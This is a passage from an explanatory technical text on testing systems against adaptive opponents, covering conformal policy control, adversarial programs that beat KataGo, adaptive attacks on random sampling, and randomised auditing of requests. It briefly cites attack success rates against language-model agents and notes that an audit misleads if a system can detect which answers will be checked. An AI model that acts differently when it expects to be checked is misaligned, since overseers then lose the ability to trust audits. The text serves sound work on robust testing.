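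Another set of tests used active learning, in which the program chooses which data points to have labelled, favouring those it is least certain about. Over 70 steps on four data sets, only the version that looked back three rounds kept its coverage. The alternatives included adaptive conformal inference, which widens or narrows its prediction sets in response to past misses and guarantees coverage only over the long run.

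For active learning, Prinster and colleagues also tried capping the probability of choosing any one data point so that its weight stayed below the threshold. With this cap, no infinite sets occurred and coverage held for all 70 steps. On some data sets the model improved more slowly at first, but the cap loosened as labelled data accumulated.

### Choosing how far to move

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using their prediction sets to choose λ. But if an engineer compares the sets for several values of λ and picks the most attractive result, that choice also depends on the data, and the weights don't correct for it. Prinster and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that the coverage guarantee then no longer holds. Picking the boldest search strategy whose estimated risk looks acceptable has the same flaw as trying a hundred versions on one test set and keeping one that passed, because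 that version may have passed by chance.

Their method, conformal policy control, includes the model's choice of inputs in the calculation. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability of proposing each sequence. The user starts with a safe policy, whose average loss is known to be at most a tolerance α, and a new policy optimised for performance. The method caps the new policy's probabilities at β times those of the safe policy, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy proposes some risky type of sequence 1% of the time and the new policy does so 60% of the time. With β = 10, the cap reduces the 60% to 10% and leaves the other 40% unchanged, so after rescaling the risky type makes up 20% of proposals.

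To set β, the method starts near zero, where the capped policy is almost the same as the safe one, and gradually raises it. At each step it reweights the past results by density ratios to estimate the capped policy's average loss. The estimate includes one imaginary future action with the worst possible loss, and the method stops raising β before the estimate exceeds α. The bound in the hospital example also relied on a largest density ratio, but the tester there had to assume that the limit held, whereas here the user enforces it.

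Prinster and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and B,

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one past data point were replaced by another. If each action either violates a constraint or doesn't, α is 20% and ε is 5%, the limit is 24%. The theorem assumes exact weights. These are again too expensive to compute, so the experiments treat all past data as if they came from a mixture of the earlier policies.

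In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial test problem that imitates protein design, in which many sequences are infeasible. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The method controlled this rate, and when the tolerated rate α was above 0.6, the search found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled search did, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Tolerating a rate above 60% is sensible when a violation only wastes one trial, but not when it injures someone.

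In active learning on three data sets with artificial constraints, the method kept violations at the 20% target and sometimes produced a more accurate model than unrestricted learning. In a two-dimensional optimisation problem, it kept violations well below the 40% limit, while a standard method exceeded that limit at all three settings tested. It also did about as well as the standard method, or better, at finding good solutions.

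Prinster and colleagues also used a related rule to filter medical answers written by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. The rule set a cut-off for confidence scores, and the filter removed claims that scored below it. The average share of false claims among those kept stayed within every target from 0.5% to 10%, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as rival methods. No policy changed in this test, so it provides little evidence about feedback.

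Conformal policy control limits the average loss over all situations but does not guarantee a limit on the loss from any single action. It also assumes that the situations keep coming from the same distribution. If a protein engineer switches to a new family of proteins, or patients start asking different questions, the old results no longer support the chosen β.

Above all, someone must be able to calculate each action's probability under both the old policy and the new one. This is easy for a program that samples from a formula, but nobody can write down the probabilities for a chemist who crosses out whatever looks wrong on the model's shortlist. Estimating them from examples is hard for long sequences, and errors in the estimates invalidate the guarantee.

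## A superhuman Go program beaten by an opponent trained against it

A protein engineer who searches for high predictions runs into a model's errors by accident, but an opponent can search for those errors on purpose. The board game Go is good for measuring the results because every game ends in a win or a loss and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the grid than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it.

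KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

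### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It had what they call gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output but could not read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program's network has this access.

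KataGo learns from both sides of its games against itself, but the adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues first matched it with early, weak versions. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

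The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The patch created a new weakness, because passing is the right move in some positions, and another adversary learned to set up those positions.

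Training a new adversary against the patched program produced a different strategy, the cyclic attack. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. A human player would save the ring by capturing the small group first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

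The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays poor Go and loses to human amateurs. One of Wang's colleagues, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

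### One program, many flaw rates

The 97.3% is a sound estimate. Both programs were frozen, so each game was a fresh draw from the same distribution, and an exact binomial calculation puts the opponent's true win rate between about 96% and 98% with 95% confidence. A count of KataGo's games against professionals would be just as sound and would show KataGo winning nearly all of them. Both results can be correct because each opponent gives KataGo a different distribution of games. If a failure is a lost game, KataGo therefore has a different flaw rate against each opponent.

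Players often summarise strength in a single rating, which works if opponents can be ranked from weak to strong. No such ranking is possible here, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs who would lose to any professional beat the adversary. KataGo's ratings are based on about two million games, all between KataGo networks, and might be mildly inflated for that reason, according to the project site. None of those networks plays like the cyclic adversary, so the ratings could be accurate for games among them without reflecting KataGo's vulnerability to the attack.

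In the hospital example, a tester could multiply the tested flaw rate by the largest density ratio to get a limit that holds after a shift. For a change of opponent, this limit is useless. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of all its moves. KataGo's own moves are equally likely in a given position whoever the opponent is, so they cancel, which leaves

density ratio of a game = ∏ (probability of the move for the new opponent) / (probability of the move for the old opponent),

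where the product runs over the opponent's moves. Suppose the opponent makes 100 moves, and each is only twice as likely to come from the adversary as from an ordinary player. The ratio is then 2^100, or about 10^30, and a tester would need more than 10^30 clean games to get any useful limit from it.

### Training on known attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against defended networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

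*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with the strongest network of December 2023, which had received about a year of this training. The original adversary won 0% of its games against this network. After further training against it, the adversary won 92% with only a slight variant of its old strategy. This further training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. More search helped the defender, but the adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

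A second adversary found an unrelated weakness, the "gift attack". It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the natural recapture is forbidden because it would repeat an earlier board. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, notes that the exact form of the repetition rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes occur harmlessly in ordinary games, and the network's predictions don't change when the rule does. Ordinary play therefore gave KataGo almost no training in when the rule matters.

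In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues tested the attacks against the resulting May 2024 network and trained another cyclic adversary against it.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Wins against December 2023 network | Wins against May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| Cyclic attack, added to training in February 2024 | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
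| Cyclic attack, trained against the May 2024 network | 65,536 | 35% | 56% |

Training KataGo on the known attacks nearly stopped them from working, but the newest adversary won more often against the later network than against the earlier one, even when KataGo used far more search.

### Nine rounds and a different architecture

A developer could also try to find the new attacks first. Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training a defender on the latest adversary and training an adversary against the new defender. The defenders quickly learned to win over 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary they had trained on, and usually beat earlier adversaries too. But the ninth adversary, which no defender had trained on, won 42% of games against the final defender even at 65,536 visits.

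As an independent check, the researchers trained another adversary against the final defender alone, starting from an early program that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. Trained with less than 5% of the defender's total training compute, it learned a version of that attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection. They also seem to have somewhat weakened the defender's ordinary play. In direct games at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo network, from which the defence had started, beat the final defender 66% of the time.

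The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's networks were convolutional, so they built up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why they misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. It also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played a program of this kind. Convolution is therefore not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program only meets an opponent with the same blind spots.

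### Why a list of past attacks is a fixed test

The gift attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. By the zero-failure bound, its true win rate against that network is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. That bound is valid for the gift attack, and a developer could collect similar results for every attack published so far. But all of those games would come from distributions fixed before the test, and the next attacker chooses a distribution after the test by training against the finished program.

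Testing a Go program against known adversaries can show that it rarely loses to any of them. An adaptive attacker searches all the adversaries it can train for the one most likely to beat the program. That adversary can win almost every game even if the known ones almost always lose. Retraining the program against the new adversary as well changes how it plays, so the attacker can then search for an adversary that beats the retrained version.

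Language-model agents also look safer against a first attempt than against a persistent attacker. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026), a benchmark, reports attack success rates of 0–1% on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% over 15 adaptive rounds. Repetition alone could explain some of that increase, since 15 independent tries at 1% each would succeed at least once 14% of the time.

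A list of attacks could protect the program if training on enough of them taught it a general defense. Tseng and colleagues think this may be possible, because learning to defend against any single fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, so faster ways of finding attacks would allow a much longer list. But the results so far suggest that the defenses don't generalize well. A human who can beat one cyclic attack can almost certainly beat the rest, because to a human they are all the same trick. The networks learned to handle each variant and then lost to the next, which differed in details such as the size and shape of the group inside the ring.

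### Go programs since 2024

KataGo has changed considerably since those tests. Its project site announced a new, very strong network in April 2026, and *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes a later series based on transformers. The win rates Tseng and colleagues measured can't be assumed to hold for these newer networks. But their own transformer failed, so the change of architecture alone is no reason to expect safety. They also cite a study in which a hybrid of the two architectures was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

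In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a live stream that the best programs can be beaten by deliberately strange, weak-looking play, even when they get nine extra stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remarks. They fit the earlier results but are much weaker evidence than the results of a thousand games.

Two lines of research address the gaps that self-play leaves. *Search-contempt* (2025) introduces a search method of the same name that steers self-play towards positions the program's network misjudges. In one example, the network rated a position as even, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, when a deeper evaluation gave −0.82. Ordinary self-play avoided that position, so training could not correct the error. The new search visits such positions often, which could make training more varied. However, it finds only errors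 that the program's own search can recognise, and KataGo's search often misses the danger to its rings.

Exact solvers replace the network's estimate with a proof. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) applies one to problems about whether a group of stones can survive. The network misjudged some of them, possibly because they contain rare patterns, such as letting the opponent capture several stones, then capturing the stones that took them. The solver settled one such problem after examining 46,557 positions. A proof covers every reply the opponent could make, so it holds against any adversary, including one trained to refute it. But each proof covers only one local problem, and nobody can solve a whole game of Go this way.

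Self-play leaves such weaknesses in other games too. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) lets an adversary remove some of the moves available to self-trained agents, mostly in small versions of poker. In one family of these games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. A tester who removed moves at random would have underestimated the damage, and by more in the larger games.

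### Robustness as a cost to the attacker

A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still increase the computing power an attack requires. Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of win rate took more computing power to gain against a defended network than against an undefended one. They think much more training of this kind could plausibly make the computing power needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. A developer could then claim that any adversary who wins must use at least a certain amount of computing power, instead of claiming that no adversary wins.

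Tseng and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. For a program V and a target win rate w,

cost(V, w) = the least computing power needed to train an adversary that beats V in at least a share w of games,

where the adversary may use no more computing power per move than V does. The minimum runs over all training methods an attacker might use. Every successful attack therefore gives an upper limit on the cost, while a failed attack gives no lower limit, because another method might have worked for less. One upper limit needs no experiment. Training a second copy of V costs as much as training V did, and the copy wins half of its games against the original. An attacker who can simply copy V's weights gets the same 50% without any training.

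A developer needs a lower limit on robustness, and the Go experiments show that failed attacks can be misleading evidence for one. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did badly against their own defenders. Someone who stopped there might have concluded that those defenders were robust, but the ninth adversary beat them all. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether the adversary that stalled at 4% would have succeeded with more training.

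Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which tests defended agents outside Go, finds that the settings that work best against one defence often fail against others. It therefore trains more than 2,300 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216. An estimate of the effort needed to beat an agent is likely to be too high if it is based on a few attackers tuned against some other defence.

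Random testing can help here if the tester samples attacks instead of games. Suppose a developer specifies a range of training methods and settings, draws 29 combinations at random, and runs each up to the same compute limit. If none produces an adversary that reaches the target win rate, the zero-failure bound limits the chance that another random run would succeed to 10%, with 95% confidence. At 1,401 GPU-days per run, the compute used to train the adversary that stalled, this would take about 40,600 GPU-days, nearly as much as the 41,511 that Tseng and colleagues estimate for the entire training of the May 2024 network. An attacker who made ten such runs could still expect up to one success, and the bound does not cover methods outside the specified range.

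The developer would also have to say what the attacker starts with. The cyclic adversary trained against the May 2024 network used 3,671 GPU-days in total, about 9% of the compute used to train the network. Nearly all of that was inherited from earlier adversaries, and the new training took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the network's compute. The adversary trained against the vision transformer used more than four times the defender's training compute in total, but its new training used less than the defender's. The totals describe what the first attacker needs, while later attackers can start from published work. The human expert who learned the cyclic attack from game records needed no training compute.

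## A random sample watched by whoever supplies the data

The Go attackers trained against a finished program, but an opponent can also react while a test is running. Suppose a company lets strangers send requests to its system and checks a random few by hand. If the senders can see which requests the company checked, they may be able to choose later requests so that the checked ones are quite different from the rest.

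Ben-Eliezer and Yogev study this as a game between a sampler and a supplier. In each round the supplier submits an item and the sampler decides at random whether to keep it. The supplier knows the sampler's method, can see the whole sample before choosing each item and has unlimited computing power, but can't predict the sampler's random choices. The supplier wins if the final sample misrepresents the data.

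The supplier of the data need not be hostile. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of navigation apps, which estimate traffic from drivers' data and then change that traffic by directing drivers to emptier roads.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev analyse two common ways of sampling. In Bernoulli sampling, the sampler keeps each item independently with probability p. In reservoir sampling, the sampler stores the first k items, then accepts the i-th item with probability k/i, and each accepted item replaces a random stored one.

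### The halving attack

Let the items be numbers between 0 and 1. The supplier keeps track of a working range, which is the whole interval at first, and always submits the midpoint. If the sampler keeps the number, the supplier moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. Eight rounds might go like this:

| Round | Working range | Number submitted | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
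| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | no |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | no |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.28125 | yes |
| 6 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 | 0.296875 | no |
| 7 | 0.28125 to 0.296875 | 0.2890625 | yes |
| 8 | 0.2890625 to 0.296875 | 0.29296875 | no |

The sampler has kept 0.25, 0.28125 and 0.2890625, the three smallest of the eight numbers. The kept numbers would have been the smallest however the coin tosses came out, because every number submitted after a kept one is larger than it, and every number submitted after a rejected one is smaller than it.

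All of the sample lies below 0.29, compared with three eighths of the data. In a long stream with p = 1%, the sample would be the smallest 1% of the numbers, so its median would be far below the true median.

Reservoir sampling is barely better. A sampler that keeps 100 items from a stream of a million accepts about 1,020 along the way, including those it later discards. The accepted items are the smallest numbers in the stream, and the final sample comes entirely from them.

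### Why a small sample would normally be enough

If the supplier had written down all the numbers in advance, a small sample would have represented them well. How small the sample can be depends on the properties the sampler wants to estimate. In this example, each property has the form "the number is at most b", for some threshold b.

Statisticians measure the richness of such a collection by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of points that the collection's rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label a single point either "yes" or "no". Given two points, no threshold can label the larger "yes" and the smaller "no", so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1.

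For data fixed in advance, a random sample of size proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, is enough to estimate the share of items with each property to within ε, for all the properties at once, with confidence 1 − δ. This holds even if there are infinitely many properties. For thresholds, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality shows that about 1,060 independent draws are enough for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. The halving attack can make estimates from a sample of that size wrong by nearly 100 percentage points.

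However, the attack does little damage to the estimate for any threshold chosen beforehand. Suppose the sampler only wants to know how many numbers are at most 0.3. After the sixth round in the table, the whole working range lies below 0.3, so every later number does too, whether or not the sampler keeps it. If the stream continues, almost all the numbers in both the sample and the data will be below 0.3. The proportion below a threshold differs greatly between the two only for thresholds close to where the working range ends up, such as 0.29, and where it ends up depends on the coin tosses. A sampler who computes a median, or looks through the sample for a striking pattern, is using a threshold that depends on the sample and can be badly misled.

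### A larger sample

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's repair is to take more items. Let R be the collection of properties and |R| the number of properties in it. They prove that a reservoir sample of

k ≥ 2 (ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

items estimates every share to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, whatever strategy the supplier uses. For an error of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, one property needs about 4,240 items and a million properties need about 15,300. The length of the stream doesn't matter.

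Real numbers between 0 and 1 allow infinitely many thresholds, so the formula gives no finite sample size for the halving attack when it uses exact real numbers. On a computer, the attack runs out of numbers because each halving needs another binary digit. Ordinary floating-point numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so the attack can last about 50 rounds after the sampler first keeps a number. If every item is a 64-bit number, there are at most 2^64 different thresholds, and a sample of about 39,700 items is enough for all of them.

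These sample sizes guarantee a good sample at the end of the stream, but someone who watches the estimate continuously needs it to be right at every moment. For a stream of a million items, a simple way to guarantee this is to treat the million moments like a million properties, so a sample of 15,300 items is enough for one property. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev reduce the dependence on the stream's length n to ln ln n by checking the sample only at widely spaced points and showing that it can't change much in between. Bernoulli sampling can't guarantee a good sample at every moment, because it usually misses the first item and then has no sample.

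### The martingale argument

For data fixed in advance, the proof for one property is short. The number of items with the property is set before sampling starts, so the number the sampler keeps follows a binomial distribution. An adaptive supplier watches the sample while deciding how many such items to submit, so that number also depends on the sampler's coin tosses, and the binomial formula no longer applies.

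Ben-Eliezer and Yogev track a running score. In Bernoulli sampling with p = 10%, the score rises by 9 when the sampler keeps an item with the property and falls by 1 when it discards one. Items without the property leave the score unchanged. For each item with the property, the expected change is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, whatever has happened so far. The score is therefore a martingale, a running quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The supplier can choose whether the next item has the property, but the expected change is zero either way.

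For a general p, the score rises by 1/p − 1 or falls by 1. After n rounds, the score is

Z = (items kept with the property)/p − (items submitted with the property).

Dividing Z by n gives the error in the estimated share, so the sampler needs |Z| to stay below εn. The standard tool for this is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales. If no step is larger than M, then

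P(|Z| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2nM²) ).

Here M is at most 1/p and t is εn, so the bound becomes 2 exp(−ε² · np · p/2), where np is the expected sample size. The extra factor of p makes this bound far too weak. With p = 1%, the sampler would need to sample about 424,000 items for a single property. The inequality allows for every step being as large as possible, but on average only one step in a hundred is a jump of nearly 100.

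An inequality that David Freedman published in 1975 takes this into account by using the variance of the steps. If the variances add up to at most V, then

P(|Z| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2V + 2Mt/3) ).

The variance of each step is at most 1/p, so V is at most n/p and the bound becomes 2 exp(−ε² · np / (2 + 2ε/3)). This bound depends on n and p only through the expected sample size np, and about 4,300 items are enough. The proof for reservoir sampling uses a different score and a similar inequality. The published theorem for Bernoulli sampling requires many more items, about 24,000, mainly because the sample size varies and the proof reserves half of the permitted error for that variation.

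To cover many properties, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev allow each estimate to fail with probability at most δ/|R|, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Replacing δ with δ/|R| in the formula for one property adds ln|R| to the logarithm, so a million properties need less than four times as many items as one.

### Whether the increase is necessary

Some collections of properties need a sample that grows with the number of properties. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove this for thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to N, even though their VC dimension is only 1. If the reservoir holds fewer than some constant times ln|R|/ln n items, an adaptive supplier can make the sample unrepresentative at least half the time. For a fixed ε, the sufficient sample size exceeds this lower limit only by a constant factor times ln n, and ln n is about 14 when a million items are supplied.

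The attack in this proof needs shorter numbers than halving does. The sampler rejects most items, so the supplier picks a number near the top of the working range instead of the middle, and each rejection then removes only a small part of the range. To defeat a Bernoulli sample of about 1,000 items out of a million, halving uses numbers with about a million binary digits, while this attack needs about 120,000, or 15 kilobytes.

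Ben-Eliezer and Yogev consider such attacks unrealistic because storing even one item would take so much memory. That argument is good for sensor readings but weaker for long documents, which can easily take up 15 kilobytes. A better reason not to worry is that the attack corrupts estimates of unusual properties. For documents, a threshold might mean "comes before this text in alphabetical order", a property few auditors would want to measure.

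The number of properties is also a crude measure of difficulty. Alon and colleagues replaced ln|R| with the Littlestone dimension, a quantity from online learning. Shao and Tao (2026) point out in *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma* that this dimension is infinite for thresholds on the real line.

### Auditing requests as they arrive

A company that checks incoming requests usually cares most about whether the system failed on each one. Because this is a single property chosen in advance, a reservoir of 4,240 requests gives the share of failures to within 5 percentage points, with 99% confidence, however the senders chose what to submit.

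When failures are rare, a resolution of 5 percentage points is too coarse, but the zero-failure bound also has a version for adaptive senders. Suppose an auditor checks each request with probability 1%, choosing at random after the request and the system's answer are fixed. The auditor then misses each failure with probability 99%, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance that m or more failures occur and the auditor misses them all is at most 0.99^m, which falls below 5% at m = 299.

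If a million requests arrive and the auditor finds no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 299 of them failed. That is a failure rate below 0.03%, the same limit a tester would get from 10,000 clean tests before release, and the auditor makes about as many checks. But the audit doesn't require the requests to be independent or to come from any fixed distribution, because all the randomness in the argument comes from the auditor's coin.

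Such an audit would catch Goodfellow's test set attack, in which the attacker keeps resubmitting one misclassified photograph. An auditor who checks 1% of 10,000 submissions will look at about 100, and nearly all will be failures. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that a large enough sample also identifies items that make up much of a stream, so the auditor could find the repeated photograph even without knowing the correct answer.

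The auditor must choose at random whether to check a request after the sender has submitted it. If the auditor checks every hundredth request, or uses a random-number generator whose output the sender can predict, the sender can put easy requests in the checked positions and difficult ones everywhere else. The audit could then find no failures even though the system fails on 99% of requests. The audit can be just as misleading if the system can detect, before it answers, that the auditor will check the result.

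An auditor may also want to search the checked requests for a language, topic or customer with an unusually high failure rate. This requires the larger sample, because the search involves many properties at once. Each group adds two properties, its share of all requests and the share of all requests that are both in the group and failures. A sample of 15,300 requests is enough to estimate these shares if they total no more than a million properties. The failure rate within a small group is much less certain, because dividing by the group's small share magnifies the error.

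Even an accurate audit of past requests does not predict future ones. Suppose a sender submits ordinary photographs throughout January and the classifier gets 2% of them wrong. An audit of a random sample correctly puts the error rate at about 2%. In February the sender submits only one photograph, over and over, that the classifier got wrong in January, so the error rate is 100%. The sample was representative of January's requests, but the sender was free to change the requests afterwards.

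Continued checking limits how long this can go on. With a 1% audit rate, the auditor catches a failure after 100 failures on average, and within 299 with 95% probability. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much harm each failure does, because each one still has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

### Fresh randomness and reused randomness

Some randomised methods work less well than this when the supplier is adaptive. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, survey methods for summarising data streams too large to store. Many of these methods draw their random numbers once, at the start, and use them for the whole stream.

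One classic algorithm estimates the sum of the squared item counts. It assigns every possible item a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds that sign to a running total each time the item occurs. If the data is fixed in advance, the square of this total equals the correct sum on average. Practical versions combine many such totals to make the estimate more precise.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible items and the supplier may withdraw an item after submitting it. The supplier tries each item once and withdraws it if the estimate falls. About 5,000 items remain, all with the same sign. The running total is then about 5,000 in size, so the estimate, which is its square, is about 25 million, while the true sum of squares is only about 5,000. The attack works because the signs that the supplier discovers are still in use, whereas a supplier who sees the old coin tosses in a random sample learns nothing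 about the next toss.

Woodruff and Zhou describe results showing that sampling remains robust when items are kept with unequal probabilities. If the sampler keeps an item with probability q and counts it as 1/q items, the expected change in the score is still zero. The sampler can even set q using everything that has happened so far, as long as q is fixed before the coin toss. An auditor could therefore check half of all medical questions and 1% of everything else, counting each medical failure found as 2 failures and each other failure as 100. The estimated total would be right on average whatever the sender does, but imprecise if most of the failures were outside medicine.

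They also cover coresets, which are small weighted summaries of large data sets, used for tasks such as clustering. A common way to build one from a stream is to summarise short blocks of data, combine the summaries in pairs, and summarise again. This method remains reliable against an adaptive supplier because the algorithm summarises each block only after it is complete, using new random numbers. Woodruff and Zhou warn that the guarantee can fail if the supplier can infer the seed of the random-number generator.

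When an algorithm has to reuse its random numbers, designers can try to hide them. One method keeps several independent copies of the algorithm and switches to an unused copy whenever the published estimate changes noticeably. Another adds noise to the output, using techniques from differential privacy, the study of how to protect individual records in published statistics. Both need extra memory, and how much depends on how often the answer changes.

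For some problems, every algorithm does much worse when the supplier can adapt. Suppose the connections of a network arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must give connected points different colours. If the network is fixed in advance and no point has more than 100 connections, a randomised algorithm with limited memory can do this with 101 colours. If the supplier sees the colouring before adding more connections, any algorithm with similar memory needs a number of colours that grows with the square of the maximum number of connections per point.

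### Randomising the input

An audit finds failures after they happen. For certain mathematical functions, a user can prevent most of them by never running the program on the chosen input alone. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum developed this method in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1994), having first presented it in 1990.

Suppose f is linear, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and P is a program that computes f but sometimes makes mistakes. To find f(x), the user draws a random r and calculates

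P(x + r) − P(r).

If P is right on both inputs, the result is f(x). For example, let f(x) be 37x modulo 101, the remainder when 37x is divided by 101, with additions and subtractions also modulo 101. The correct value of f(20) is 33. Suppose that P returns 0 for the input 20 and is right for the other 100 inputs. An opponent who knows this can submit 20 every time, and P will always be wrong. But if the user draws r = 64, P runs on 84 and 64 and returns 78 and 45, and the difference is 33. The method fails only if r is 0 or 20, 2 of the 101 possible values.

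Whatever x is, r and x + r are each uniformly random. If P is wrong on 1% of uniformly random inputs, each of the two runs has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%. The user can reduce the chance of a wrong answer by repeating the calculation with new values of r and taking the most common answer. With three repetitions, the chance of a wrong majority is at most about 0.12%, and with five it is below 0.01%.

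A random test before release therefore gives an error bound that holds for any input an opponent may choose later. If 3,000 tests on uniformly random inputs find no errors, we can be 95% confident that P's flaw rate is at most 0.1%. If it is, the corrected calculation is wrong at most 0.2% of the time on any chosen x. The most likely answer is then right for every input, so Goodfellow's objection to random answers, that the most likely answer to some input may be wrong, does not apply here.

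The opponent must choose x without knowing r, and P must be a fixed program. The opponent can choose any pattern for P's mistakes, but a program that remembers its earlier inputs could be written to work out x from the two runs and return a wrong answer.

The test doesn't need a list of correct answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a tester that draws random pairs of inputs and checks whether P(x₁) + P(x₂) equals P(x₁ + x₂). A program that always returns 0 would pass this check, so the tester also checks that raising the input by 1 changes the output by the right amount, which is 37 in the example. For multiplication of two numbers modulo a third, about 6,900 checks of the first kind and 190 of the second will reject, with 99% probability, any program that is wrong on at least 1/16 of random inputs. If a program passes, a user can correct its errors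 by splitting each factor into two random parts and adding the four products. If each product is wrong with probability at most 1/16, the sum is right at least three quarters of the time, and about 55 repetitions raise the reliability to 99%.

All of this depends on random self-reducibility, which means that the value of f at any input must be easy to calculate from its values at other inputs, each of which is random when considered on its own. Linear functions on a finite set such as the numbers modulo 101 have this property, as do matrix multiplication over a finite field and polynomials over a large enough finite field. However, a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 runs, so a 1% error rate can grow to (d + 1)%. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) applies the idea to calculations on devices that an attacker can tamper with.

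A function with this structure can't have a few hard inputs among many easy ones, because anyone who can solve the easy ones can use them to solve the rest. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* makes the same point by saying that if such a problem is intractable in the worst case, it is also intractable on average. Nobody knows how to do anything similar for the tumour detector. Adding a random image to a slide does not produce another slide from the population on which the detector was tested, and no formula gives one patient's diagnosis from those of randomly chosen others.

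## An auditor who picks each test after seeing the last result

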